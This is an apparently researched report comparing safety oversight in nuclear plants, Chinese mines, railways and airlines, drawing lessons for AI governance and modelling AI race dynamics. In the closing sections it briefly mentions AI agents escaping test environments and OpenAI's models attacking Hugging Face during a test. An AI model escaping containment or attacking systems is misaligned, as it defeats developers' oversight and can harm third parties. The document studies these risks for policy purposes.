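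Staff at the two plants rarely spoke out. Brown found one whistleblower in four decades, a KGB agent who reported what people downwind of Mayak were breathing. Nobody blew the whistle at Hanford until the 1980s. Both governments housed the workers in privileged towns with good schools, cheap homes and well-stocked shops. Richland, the town beside Hanford, had no elections or private property, because the federal government owned it and the contractor ran it. A worker who complained could lose a home as well as a job.

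Secrecy at Hanford began to end in 1986, when the US Energy Department released thousands of pages of documents under public pressure. The reporter who found the Green Run in them recalls in The Spokesman-Review's *Nagasaki bomb was the opening act of Hanford’s nuclear mission* that they revealed the release of nearly a million curies of iodine between 1944 and 1957. Citizens then used freedom-of-information law to get most of the Green Run report declassified, and the department ordered a study of the doses residents had received.

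The exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev described the Mayak explosion in a British magazine in 1976. Files the CIA released the following year showed that American intelligence had known about it and kept quiet. The Soviet government confirmed the explosion only in 1989. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) attributes the confirmation to the new openness that followed Chernobyl.

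The Green Run stayed secret for 37 years and the Mayak explosion for 32. Elections, courts and a free press made little difference while the work was a military secret. They mattered later because Americans could force their government to release documents, whereas Soviet citizens had to wait for their leaders to change policy.

Soviet leaders had the information in this case. Doctors examined the Techa villagers every year, took blood and opened a file on every newborn. Brown argues that officials dared to ask what chronic radiation does to people because they could suppress the answer, while American agencies often avoided asking. The files later became the basis for three decades of joint research with the United States, which ended its funding after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

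### The flaw behind Chernobyl

Chernobyl is closer to the autocrat's information problem, in which bad news fails to reach the people who need it. The Soviet Union's RBMK reactors had two weaknesses that became dangerous together. Water in the core absorbed some of the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going, so when water boiled into steam, the reaction could speed up and boil more water. The second weakness was in the control rods, which operators lower to stop the reaction in an emergency. Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbs neutrons. Lowering a fully raised rod first replaced water at the bottom of the core with graphite, which sped up the reaction for a few seconds.

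Engineers discovered the rod fault at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. According to INSAG-7, the 1992 report *The Chernobyl Accident* by the IAEA's safety advisory group, the chief designer told the other RBMK plants about the fault and promised to correct it, but made no changes. His organisation also planned to restrict how far operators could raise the rods, but never did. People in the industry apparently thought that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

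In 1975, an accident at the Leningrad plant had already damaged the fuel in a reactor of the same type as Chernobyl's. In response, the authorities required operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core, but did not explain that the reactor could become unstable with fewer. According to an operator's account in Nuclear Engineering International, staff at Chernobyl thought the rule was meant to keep the power evenly spread. INSAG-7 says they did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident.

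On the night of 25 to 26 April 1986, the Chernobyl staff were testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly keep the cooling pumps running. Reactor power fell far below the planned level. The staff pulled out nearly all the control rods to raise it, then ran the test at 200 megawatts of heat instead of 700. The computer that calculated the rod margin was about 50 metres from the controls and needed 10 to 15 minutes for each result, so they probably did not know how far the margin was below the required minimum. When they triggered the emergency shutdown, the reactor exploded before the rods could complete their 18-second descent.

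INSAG is not certain exactly what started the final surge, but it thinks the control rods were probably decisive. A failed pump or a burst fuel channel could have caused much the same accident.

### Who got the blame

That August, Soviet experts presented their account in Vienna. They admitted some design problems, as the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported, but left out the rod fault and mainly blamed the operators for breaking rules. INSAG had little other information and largely accepted this account in its first report, INSAG-1. Western nuclear professionals also endorsed it, according to Nuclear Engineering International, while stressing how different their own reactors were. In 1987 a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director and two senior engineers to ten years in labour camps.

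Western analysts worked out the rod effect from the published data, and Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987. INSAG-7, published in November 1992 after the Soviet Union had collapsed, moved much of the blame for Chernobyl from the operators to the design and the regulator. It found that several of the supposed violations had broken no rule. For example, no rule forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts, and the chief engineer had approved switching off the emergency cooling. INSAG still judged the operators harshly for changing the test as they went along.

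INSAG-7 also describes a regulator that was not independent and could not resist pressure to produce electricity. Regime and ownership are hardest to separate here, because the same state designed, ran and inspected the reactors and controlled the newspapers. State ownership alone could explain the weak regulator, but it less easily explains the misleading account in Vienna, which no Soviet journalist, court or legislator was free to challenge.

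### The warning before Three Mile Island

A private company in a democracy could also fail to pass on a warning. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and cooling water escaped. Misleading instrument readings made the operators think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes.

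Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor's builder, Babcock & Wilcox, saw that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. In February 1978 he urged the company to send its customers new instructions, but the proposal stalled between two departments and none went out. On 28 March 1979 the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, and the operators made the same mistake. About half the core melted, although little radiation escaped.

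The failure before Three Mile Island resembles the one before Chernobyl. In both cases the designers knew about a danger that the operators did not understand. They had about 18 months to act in the American case and three years in the Soviet one. But President Carter appointed a commission within two weeks of the accident, and by the end of October 1979 it had published the story of Dunn's memo. A comparable account of Chernobyl took more than six years to appear.

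Other countries could learn from the American findings, but the IAEA's director general wrote in the foreword to INSAG-7 that Soviet plants had not acted on the lessons about studying operating experience and training staff.

### INPO and the power of peers

American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. It collects fault reports from every plant, tells the other plants which faults matter, and sends experienced staff to inspect each plant about every two years. The inspection reports are confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants rate against the others, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance premium.

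In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explained that companies accepted this because, after Three Mile Island, each utility knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. Peer pressure had limits, though. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives left.

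Both bodies can fail. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the source of the missed warning, found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had let the owner delay an inspection by several weeks, and its inspector general found that a wish to save the company money had strongly influenced the decision.

### Fukushima's captured regulator

Japan is a liberal democracy, and a private company, TEPCO, ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres there, far above the plant's defences. Managers asked for more research instead of building a higher wall. TEPCO gave the regulator the figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later a wave of about that size flooded the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

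Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2000 an inspector who had worked for General Electric told the authorities that TEPCO had concealed cracks in a reactor, and officials gave his name to the company. This showed staff that the company could learn their names if they reported problems. The public learned of the cover-up in 2002.

Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission to investigate the Fukushima accident. The commission could demand documents, and it broadcast its hearings. In July 2012 it called the accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The regulator was captured, meaning it served the industry it was supposed to supervise. Japan replaced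 it with a more independent agency that September.

| | Chernobyl | Three Mile Island | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regime and owner** | autocracy, state | democracy, private | democracy, private |
| **Missed warning** | rod fault, 1983 | stuck valve, 1977 | tsunami estimate, 2008 |
| **Who failed to act** | designers | reactor's maker | operator and regulator |
| **Time from accident to full official account** | 6½ years | 7 months | 16 months |

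Three accidents are too few to show which regime has fewer accidents, but they suggest that democracy helps mainly after an accident has happened. Free elections and a free press did not lead to action on the warnings, partly because hardly anyone outside the industry knew about them. Once an accident had drawn attention, independent investigators had the power to find out what had happened, and nobody could stop them from publishing their findings.

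### State and private owners under one government

Comparing public and private facilities within the United States holds regime type constant. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared public and private facilities among 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and among 4,277 larger water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. They adjusted for factors such as size, earlier violations, local income, state and year.

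| Outcome | Government-owned compared with private |
|---|---|
| Breaking air rules in a given year | 9% more likely |
| Serious or persistent air violations | 20% more likely |
| Violations of drinking-water health standards | 14% more |
| Failures to test or report water quality properly | 29% more |
| Fine after an air violation | 20% less likely |

The absolute differences are small. Only about 5% of the power plants and hospitals had a serious air violation in a given year, so a 20% increase means about one extra facility in a hundred. Two other measures of punishment also suggested leniency, but neither difference was statistically significant. The gap in air violations was also not statistically significant when Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility.

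They attribute the pattern to politics. A public manager often has to ask elected officials for the money to fix a problem, while a private one can usually raise prices. Fining a public water utility takes money from the people the law is meant to protect, and a regulator can hardly shut the utility down. Public agencies also have allies in government. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, then got Congress to exempt the dam.

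By contrast, Earnhart and Jacobson suggest in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* that managers of public sewage works may respond more strongly to regulators because they have motives other than money. Chinese coal mines allow a similar comparison of owners under an autocracy.

From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that competed in electricity markets. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change at those that were not, to control for nationwide trends.

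Safety seems to have improved at the reactors that were sold. In a summary of the study, Hausman reports declines in unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure. The individual estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Output also rose by about 10%, so the improvement did not come from running the plants less.

However, Lei and Tsai (2019) argued that this research had errors in its data and methods. After correcting these errors, they found a much smaller effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns, and no significant effect before 2008. The safest reading is that the sales did not make reactors noticeably more dangerous.

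Most of the sellers in the study were already private companies, so it does not test state ownership. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) points out that a "public utility" in America is a company that serves the public, often at prices set by a regulator. The main change was in who lost money when a reactor stopped.

A 1,000-megawatt reactor that closes for 30 days after a fault loses 720,000 megawatt-hours of output. If each megawatt-hour would have earned $30 above running costs, the closure costs the owner $21.6 million. A repair that lowers the chance of such a closure by ten percentage points would save an owner in a competitive market $2.16 million on average. A regulated utility that could recover 80% of its loss from customers would save only $432,000 from the same repair.

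This incentive depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, as Hausman stresses. It also does too little to prevent the worst accidents, because the law caps the damages an owner must pay. The incentive weakens when a plant is about to close permanently.

Benson found that similar market reforms outside the United States and Canada brought modest gains in reliability or none. France's single state-controlled operator once ran its reactors more reliably than American companies. One explanation was that it used standard designs and could easily pass lessons between sites. From 2009 to 2018, however, American reactors were available 92% of the time and French ones 73%. Reliability is not the same as safety, but the reversal makes it hard to credit either state or private owners with a lasting advantage.

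Scrutiny before a plant opens may also affect safety. Benson's *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that American reactors whose licensing reviews took 1% longer had about 0.4% fewer reported incidents. From the 1970s, politically liberal states were more likely to intervene in these federal reviews. Soviet regions had no comparable right to question a reactor before it was built.

### What carries over to AI

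Like Babcock & Wilcox, an AI developer may learn of a dangerous fault that its customers or rivals do not understand, then lose the warning between two of its own teams. If a safety team limits what an AI agent can access without explaining why, an engineer in a hurry may also treat the limit as a formality, much as the Chernobyl staff treated the rod margin.

The incentive Hausman describes also exists in AI wherever officials can take a model off the market, as they did with Fable 5. Liability is also limited in AI, because a developer cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

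Other features of nuclear safety apply less well to AI. Reactor operators guard mainly against one hazard, the escape of radioactive material. They understand its physics and can measure it. AI developers face several hazards at once, and nobody has seen the worst of them happen. An INPO inspector knows what a well-run reactor looks like, but experts still disagree about what would show that a highly capable model is safe.

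Operators also run the same reactor design for decades, so a fault at Ignalina in 1983 was still present at Chernobyl in 1986. An AI developer may replace its model within months, which may leave a report about the old one of little use. Lessons about methods should last longer. If one company's agents escape from a test environment, a rival that tests its models in a similar way can check its own environment for the same weakness.

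INPO's members share the consequences of one another's accidents, and this is probably the hardest part of INPO to copy. After the Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany closed eight reactors and decided to give up nuclear power. AI companies might suffer together after a very large disaster, but after a smaller one customers could move to a rival. American utilities in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so they did not lose customers by telling other utilities about a faulty valve. An AI developer that describes a dangerous new ability, however, also tells its competitors what its model can do.

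Hanford becomes the more relevant comparison if a government takes over frontier development or classifies it. Safety staff would work for the same state as the people who wanted the weapon, and outsiders might wait decades to learn what happened. Konisky and Teodoro's results suggest that regulators would also be more reluctant to punish such a project than a private one, even in a democracy.

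## Mines, railways and airlines in China

China's coal mines killed about 7,000 people in 2002 and about 220 in 2025, according to official figures. Most of this improvement is real, although local officials hid some deaths to protect their careers. China's railways and airlines, which are mostly state-run, also became much safer, but outsiders had very different powers to check on each.

### Coal deaths since 2000

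Chinese officials usually measure coal safety in deaths per million tonnes of coal.

| Year | Deaths per million tonnes |
|---|---|
| 2000 | nearly 6 |
| 2005 | 2.81 |
| 2010 | 0.749 |
| 2012 | 0.374 |
| 2015 | 0.162 |
| 2020 | 0.059 |
| 2023 | 0.094 |
| 2025 | 0.045 |

The 2012 figure comes from Mining Monthly's *Chinese mines safer but deaths still mounting*, and the latest from the National Bureau of Statistics of China. The rate has fallen by about 99% since 2000, despite a setback in 2023, when an open-pit mine in Inner Mongolia collapsed and killed 53 people. Shi and Xi's *Race to Safety* (2018) cites an estimate that China's rate in 2000 was 140 times the American rate. China's rate is now roughly what the American rate was in 2000. The risk to each miner has fallen less than the rate in the table, because machines now let each miner produce far more coal.

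Tim Wright, a historian of China's coal industry, has doubted some of these figures. In 2013 he told Radio Free Asia that an improvement of about 30% in one year was hard to believe, according to an article reposted by China Labour Bulletin, a workers' rights group in Hong Kong. But in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record* (2021), he concluded that the figures almost certainly reflect a remarkable improvement.

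Even if officials counted every death in 2000 but only one in ten in 2025, the true rate in 2025 would be 0.45, still more than 90% lower than in 2000. The largest accidents are also hard to hide. Between October 2004 and December 2005, six accidents each killed more than 100 miners. No coal mine accident has killed that many since November 2009.

Wright partly credits economic development, a changing labour market and a healthier coal industry, but thinks government policy was central to the speed and size of the improvement. Selectorate theory would not predict such an effort on behalf of poor miners whose support the leadership does not need to stay in power. Shi and Xi point to a motive the theory leaves out, the party's fear that public anger over the deaths would lead to unrest.

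### State mines and township mines

According to official figures, in 2002 the large state-owned mines had a little over 1 death per million tonnes of coal, mines owned by local governments had about 4, and township and village mines had about 12. The township and village mines, many of which private operators ran under contract, produced about a third of the coal but accounted for more than two-thirds of the deaths.

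Ownership may explain only part of the gap, because township mines were also usually small, with little machinery, poor ventilation and untrained workers. A private company with the money and engineers of a large state mine might have been as safe. Press coverage doesn't settle how much ownership mattered, because party newspapers have reported less on accidents at state-owned mines than at private ones.

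The government closed more than 9,000 small mines in the years after 2006, according to Mining Monthly. If township mines produced a third of the coal at 12 deaths per million tonnes and all other mines averaged 2, the national rate would be 5.3. If every township mine then closed and the others replaced its output, the rate would fall to 2 without any mine becoming safer. That would be a large part of the improvement, but the remaining mines must also have become much safer for the rate to fall below 0.1.

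### Central and local supervision

In 1998 the central government handed control of its large mines to the provinces. It began to centralise safety supervision again around 2000. The state owned the mines throughout, so researchers could study a change of supervisor without privatisation also affecting the results.

Jia and Nie (2017), in *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, found that coal mine death rates were higher when local authorities had control. They attribute this to collusion, in which a local government lets a mine use dangerous but profitable methods because it wants the jobs and taxes the mine provides. Consistent with this, the increase was larger where regulators had characteristics that made collusion easier.

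Jia and Nie's 2011 draft covers the provinces from 1995 to 2005 and compares 1998 to 2000, when control was local, with the centralised years before and after. Their model predicts fewer deaths where the media expose accidents. The period of local control was short, and low coal prices in the late 1990s left mines with less money for safety. The study is good evidence of a link between local control and deaths, but weaker evidence of how many deaths collusion caused.

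### Competition between cities

A provincial government compares its city leaders with one another when deciding whom to promote. After 2000, coal mine deaths counted for more in these comparisons. Shi and Xi reasoned that when neighbouring cities reduce their deaths, a city's leaders look worse unless they do the same. Deaths in coal cities of the same province should therefore rise and fall together.

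This pattern appears in quarterly data on 163 cities from 2001 to 2011. Shared coal prices or similar geology could also produce it, but then nearby cities in different provinces should show it too, and they did not. The pattern was stronger between cities with similar incomes, after the government toughened penalties in 2005, and as a national party congress approached. It was weaker where the city's leader had been born locally.

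Shi and Xi concluded that false reporting probably did not explain the pattern, though some may have occurred. To test whether officials had copied one another's false reports, they looked at the fourth quarter, when the pressure to meet annual targets is greatest, and at cities' distance from the provincial capital.

Competition doesn't guarantee safety, however. Deaths in neighbouring areas can also rise together, and a leader whose neighbours are all careless has little to fear from being compared with them. Shi and Xi also cite earlier research that found provincial death rates fell before the annual political meetings, so some of the safety effort may have been temporary.

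They argue that competition works only if the provincial government has a tangible and reliable measure of safety and cares enough about that measure to let it affect careers. In one city in Guangdong in 2009, social order and workplace safety together made up 10% of a local leader's score.

### Companies with friends in government

A company can weaken this system by hiring a former official. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) compared worker deaths at listed Chinese companies with and without political connections. They counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had held a senior government post.

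Politically connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees from 2008 to 2013, compared with 0.024 at other companies, according to *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China*, NBER's summary of a study by Fisman and Wang. After adjusting for other differences, Fisman and Wang found that the death rate at connected companies was two to three times as high. The pattern also held within companies over time, so it wasn't just that dangerous companies tended to hire former officials.

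Connected companies received fewer reports of major safety violations than other companies in years without a fatal accident, but about as many in years with one. Connections thus seem to have helped them avoid safety rules more than escape blame after an accident. The link between connections and deaths was weaker in provinces where safety regulators had to meet safety targets to win promotion.

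### Death ceilings and suspicious numbers

Such targets also gave officials a reason to lie. From 2004 the central government set each province "death ceilings", annual limits on deaths from each type of accident. Officials whose province exceeded a ceiling could lose their chance of promotion.

In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Fisman and Wang compared the number of deaths each province reported with its ceiling. Reported totals were often just below the ceiling and rarely just above it, a pattern statisticians call bunching.

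Suppose many provinces each have a ceiling of 100 deaths a year. Chance affects how many people die, so about as many provinces should end the year slightly above the ceiling as slightly below it. False reports would change those results.

| Deaths in the year | Provinces expected | Provinces reported |
|---|---|---|
| 91–95 | 22 | 22 |
| 96–100 | 20 | 32 |
| 101–105 | 18 | 6 |
| 106–110 | 16 | 16 |

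Twelve fewer provinces than expected report death totals just above their ceiling, and twelve more than expected report totals just below it. Honest effort is unlikely to produce such a sharp break, because one bus crash can push a careful province over. Officials might have prevented the last few deaths by closing mines in December, but they could more easily have left a subcontracted worker out of the count or recorded a mine accident as a natural disaster.

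In this example, if each of the twelve provinces removes four deaths, officials hide 48, which is less than 1% of all the deaths in the table. Bunching can therefore be strong evidence of cheating even when the overall trend is nearly right. Bunching would not reveal a practice that lowers every province's figures by the same proportion, because that would leave no gap at the ceiling.

Local officials and owners can also hide whole accidents. In January 2013 a flood killed four workers at the Jinyuan mine in Gansu province. The owners tried to conceal it, but a whistleblower told the safety authorities, who punished 33 people, according to China Labour Bulletin.

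### The hidden tunnels at Liushenyu

In January 2026, safety officials in Shanxi, China's main coal province, announced that the province's mining death rate had fallen by 73.7% since 2021, according to GMT8 Press' *During the "14th Five-Year Plan" period, Shanxi's coal production increased* (2026). Four months later, on 22 May, a gas explosion at Shanxi's Liushenyu mine killed at least 82 people, more than the average number of coal mining deaths in the whole country over four months of 2025.

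The mine's private owner kept two sets of plans, Chen and Woo reported for Reuters, citing Chinese state media. One showed the real mine, and the other, for inspectors, left out some of its tunnels. When inspectors came, someone outside warned the workers, who closed fake doors made of wire mesh and plastic sacks covered in mortar, then smeared them with coal ash. The official log recorded 124 people underground at the time of the blast, but there were 247. The 123 people missing from the log had no location trackers, which made them harder to rescue. The mine had also deliberately avoided installing gas monitors.

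Official output did not include coal from the hidden tunnels. The death rate might also have left out deaths from a small accident among unlogged workers, but 82 deaths were too many to hide.

Regulators had flagged the mine's risk two years before the disaster, according to Associated Press' *82 dead in China's worst coal mine disaster in years* (2026). In 2025 they found concealed work areas there and fined the company, which carried on. Concealment was common enough that the national mine safety agency shut 510 hidden work areas nationwide that year, according to Caixin Global's *Deadly Mine Blast Exposes Hidden Operations in China's Coal Sector* (2026).

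The government responded harshly to the explosion, detaining company officials and investigating the county's party chief, who had inspected the mine a few months earlier (Phoebe Zhang, *In China's coal country, party chief called to account*, 2026). By July it was also investigating a leading regional safety official for corruption (ABC News, *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion*, 2026). Safety checks cut supply, and national coal output in June was 9.7% lower than a year earlier (Reuters, *China's June coal output falls 9.7% year-on-year after mine accident*, 2026). Gas monitors and trackers at Liushenyu would have cost a fraction of the value of that lost production.

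### The Wenzhou train collision

On 23 July 2011, lightning damaged signalling equipment on a high-speed line near the eastern city of Wenzhou. One train stopped on a viaduct. Because of a design flaw, a signal behind it showed green instead of red, and a second train ran into the first. The crash killed 40 people and injured more than 170.

Passengers posted about the crash within minutes on Weibo, a Chinese social network. People were soon sharing pictures of diggers breaking up the front carriage and burying pieces of it beside the track. Many suspected that the railway ministry was destroying evidence. A spokesman said that workers had buried the wreckage to make room for the rescue, and that he believed this whether or not his listeners did. Rescuers had found a two-year-old girl alive about 21 hours after the crash, when officials had already said there were no more survivors.

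Propaganda officials told newspapers to follow the official account, and some editors dropped pages they had already prepared. But the anger online was too widespread to ignore. Premier Wen Jiabao went to the site five days after the crash and promised an open investigation. The government changed the membership of the first investigation team after people complained that it included railway officials.

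In its report that December, the team blamed the signal's design, careless approval of the equipment and poor management after the lightning strike, and held 54 officials responsible. China also lowered the top speed of its fastest trains and slowed the approval of new lines.

The railway ministry had operated the trains, written the safety rules and investigated accidents, which gave it the same conflict of interest as the Soviet nuclear authorities. In March 2013 the government abolished the ministry and split its work between a state company, which took over the trains, and a new safety agency. The crash was one of several reasons for the change. The ministry also had enormous debts, and its head had lost his job over corruption five months before the collision. No later accident on China's high-speed lines has killed anywhere near as many people, although the network has grown about sixfold.

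At Wenzhou, passengers raised the alarm and forced the government to investigate its own ministry, but they had no legal right to an answer. The government later made such campaigns riskier. In September 2013, China's highest court ruled that people could go to prison for a defamatory post if others shared it 500 times.

### Foreign checks on Chinese airlines

Flying in China was dangerous in the early 1990s. A crash near Guilin killed 141 people in 1992, and one near Xi'an killed 160 in 1994. But after a crash in the northeast killed 44 people in August 2010, Chinese airlines flew for more than eleven years without a fatal crash.

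The largest Chinese airlines are state-owned, and the government supervises them much as it supervises its large mines. But airlines also had to satisfy foreigners. James Fallows's *China Airborne* (2012) describes how Chinese officials worked with Boeing and American regulators to improve training, maintenance and air traffic control. China based many of its aviation rules on American ones.

Foreign governments could also apply pressure. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether other countries' regulators meet international standards. If a regulator fails, its country's airlines cannot open new routes to the United States. Insurers and aircraft leasing companies also have reasons to avoid careless airlines. A Chinese official who covered up poor maintenance therefore risked losing foreign business, a risk that county chiefs in Shanxi did not face.

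The foreign checks were much weaker after a crash. On 21 March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737 dived into a hillside in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. American investigators joined the investigation because the aircraft was made in the United States, and they helped recover data from the flight recorders. That May, the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials thought someone in the cockpit had deliberately caused the dive.

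In brief updates in 2023 and 2024, China's aviation regulator reported no problems with the aircraft, the crew's qualifications or the weather before the dive. In 2025 it reportedly refused to release more information, saying that doing so could endanger national security and social stability. It has not published its full findings.

International rules call for a final report within a year if possible, but China faces no serious penalty for withholding one. Other airlines need the report to know whether to look for a mechanical fault or change how they supervise pilots. The safety records of China Eastern before the crash and of Chinese airlines generally are still good evidence of safer flying, because nobody can hide the loss of an airliner.

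### Which conditions AI meets

In all three industries, people could count the harm. Coal mining also had targets that affected officials' careers, while airlines had the strongest outside checks. Catastrophic AI risk compares badly with each industry in these respects.

| | Can people count the harm? | Does it affect officials' careers? | Who outside the government can check? |
|---|---|---|---|
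| Coal mines | yes, but small accidents can stay hidden | yes, through targets | whistleblowers and some journalists |
| High-speed trains | yes | yes, at least after a disaster | passengers |
| Airlines | yes | yes | foreign regulators, manufacturers and insurers |
| Catastrophic AI risk | no | no known target | foreign researchers, for models they can reach |

A ceiling on deaths from AI catastrophes would achieve nothing, because every province would report zero deaths until the first catastrophe, leaving city leaders with nothing to compete over. Even in coal mining, where accidents are frequent, four years of falling deaths gave no warning of the explosion at Liushenyu.

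The government could set targets for something it can measure sooner. If it judged local officials by the number of reports of AI agents breaking out of test environments, they would have a reason to discourage reporting. It could instead judge them by whether developers in their city had completed dangerous-capability tests and fixed the problems found. Officials would then gain nothing by hiding a bad result, as long as inspectors could check that the tests were genuine.

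If the CAC published the scores from China's content assessment, researchers could look for bunching, an unusual number of scores just above the 90% pass mark. They would have to interpret any bunching carefully, because a developer may honestly retrain a model until it passes. Bunching would be more suspicious if it appeared when developers tested their own models but not when outsiders repeated the tests.

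The coal studies also suggest that local governments should not supervise AI developers. Hangzhou's leaders, for example, benefit from the growth of DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are both based there. The CAC's role in approving chatbots reduces the danger of collusion but doesn't remove it, because the central government also wants these companies to succeed. Mistral's ties to a former French minister suggest that democracies have this problem too.

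European regulators could play a role like the FAA's, because a Chinese developer that tested a powerful model to comply with the AI Act would probably use some of the same tests at home. But Europe would have no leverage over a model that a company uses only inside China, and foreign regulators could find it as hard to inspect as the tunnels behind Liushenyu's fake doors.

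## Competition between states and its effect on safety

Foreign regulators could press Chinese airlines to be careful because both China and the foreign countries wanted the flights. The United States and China treat AI more like a race, and a developer that fears losing has a reason to cut its safety work, whether its government is democratic or authoritarian.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has five symbols:

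| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *n* | number of teams |
| *c* | a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *µ* |
| *µ* | the highest possible capability; the larger it is, the less a team gains by skimping on safety |
| *s* | the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| *e* | enmity, or how much a team dislikes a rival's success, from 0 to 1 |

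Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so more precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0, so it doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then settle on the same safety level, at which none can gain by changing its own level alone:

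*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*), or 1 if the result is higher than 1

If an American and a Chinese team, with *µ* at 0.8 and *e* at 1, both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning, and its prospects are worth 0.5. If the American team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 62%, and its prospects are worth 0.62 × 0.9, or 0.56. The Chinese team has the same reason to cut. Both stop at a safety level of 0.8 / (1 × 2), or 0.4, because another cut of 0.1 by either team would lower the value of its prospects from 0.20 to about 0.19. At that level, the chance of disaster is 60%. If *e* were 0.5, they would stop at 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be 20%.

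What the teams know also matters. With the same *µ*, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 20% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 64% | 73% |
| Everyone knows both | 49% | 73% |

The model has no symbol for the form of government. If a second American team replaced the Chinese one and *e* stayed the same, every number above would stay the same too. A difference in regime therefore raises the danger only if it raises enmity. (Secrecy under an autocracy could also change what the teams know, but the model treats that as a separate matter.)

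A difference in regime does seem to raise enmity between rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects a halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". An American developer who would half accept a domestic rival's victory but dreads a Chinese one would move from the left column to the right. But enmity can also be high between developers in the same country.

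### Where the model falls short

Nobody has measured *µ* or *e*, so these percentages are only illustrations. The model also leaves out governments that might punish a careless team and customers who might prefer a careful one. In the model, each team chooses its safety level once and feels the same enmity towards every other team. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in the model hurts all teams equally. The disaster also happens only after a team has won, whereas OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test.

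Later models differ on whether a race is inevitable. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time, from a full stop to the maximum. The danger depends on how far the leading AI model has moved beyond what safety research can handle. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and going slowly are both stable, so the outcome depends largely on what each company expects the other to do. Going slowly becomes easier to sustain if safety research advances faster, the danger is greater, or the companies care more about the future. But even very fast safety research does not rule out a race.

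Faster development can also do harm even when no team deliberately cuts its precautions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives the example of AI systems that help with safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of these systems before a more capable one replaces it, so they finish less safety research by the time any given capability arrives.

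### Promises to stop alone

American developers wrote their safety policies much as the 2013 model predicts. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that such commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company kept a narrower commitment to delay if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

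OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and publicly announce the adjustment, and it would have to remain more careful than that developer. Google DeepMind warned in its framework that one company's security measures would do much less good if others did not adopt them.

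The clauses that let developers relax their safeguards in response to competitors are good evidence that developers watch one another. They are weaker evidence about rivalry between states, because the competitor could be in the United States or in China. They also limit what California's SB 53 can achieve, since a developer that uses such a clause is still following its own published framework.

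The US government has used foreign competition as an argument against AI regulation. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, President Trump wrote that the country was in a race with adversaries and that its companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win.

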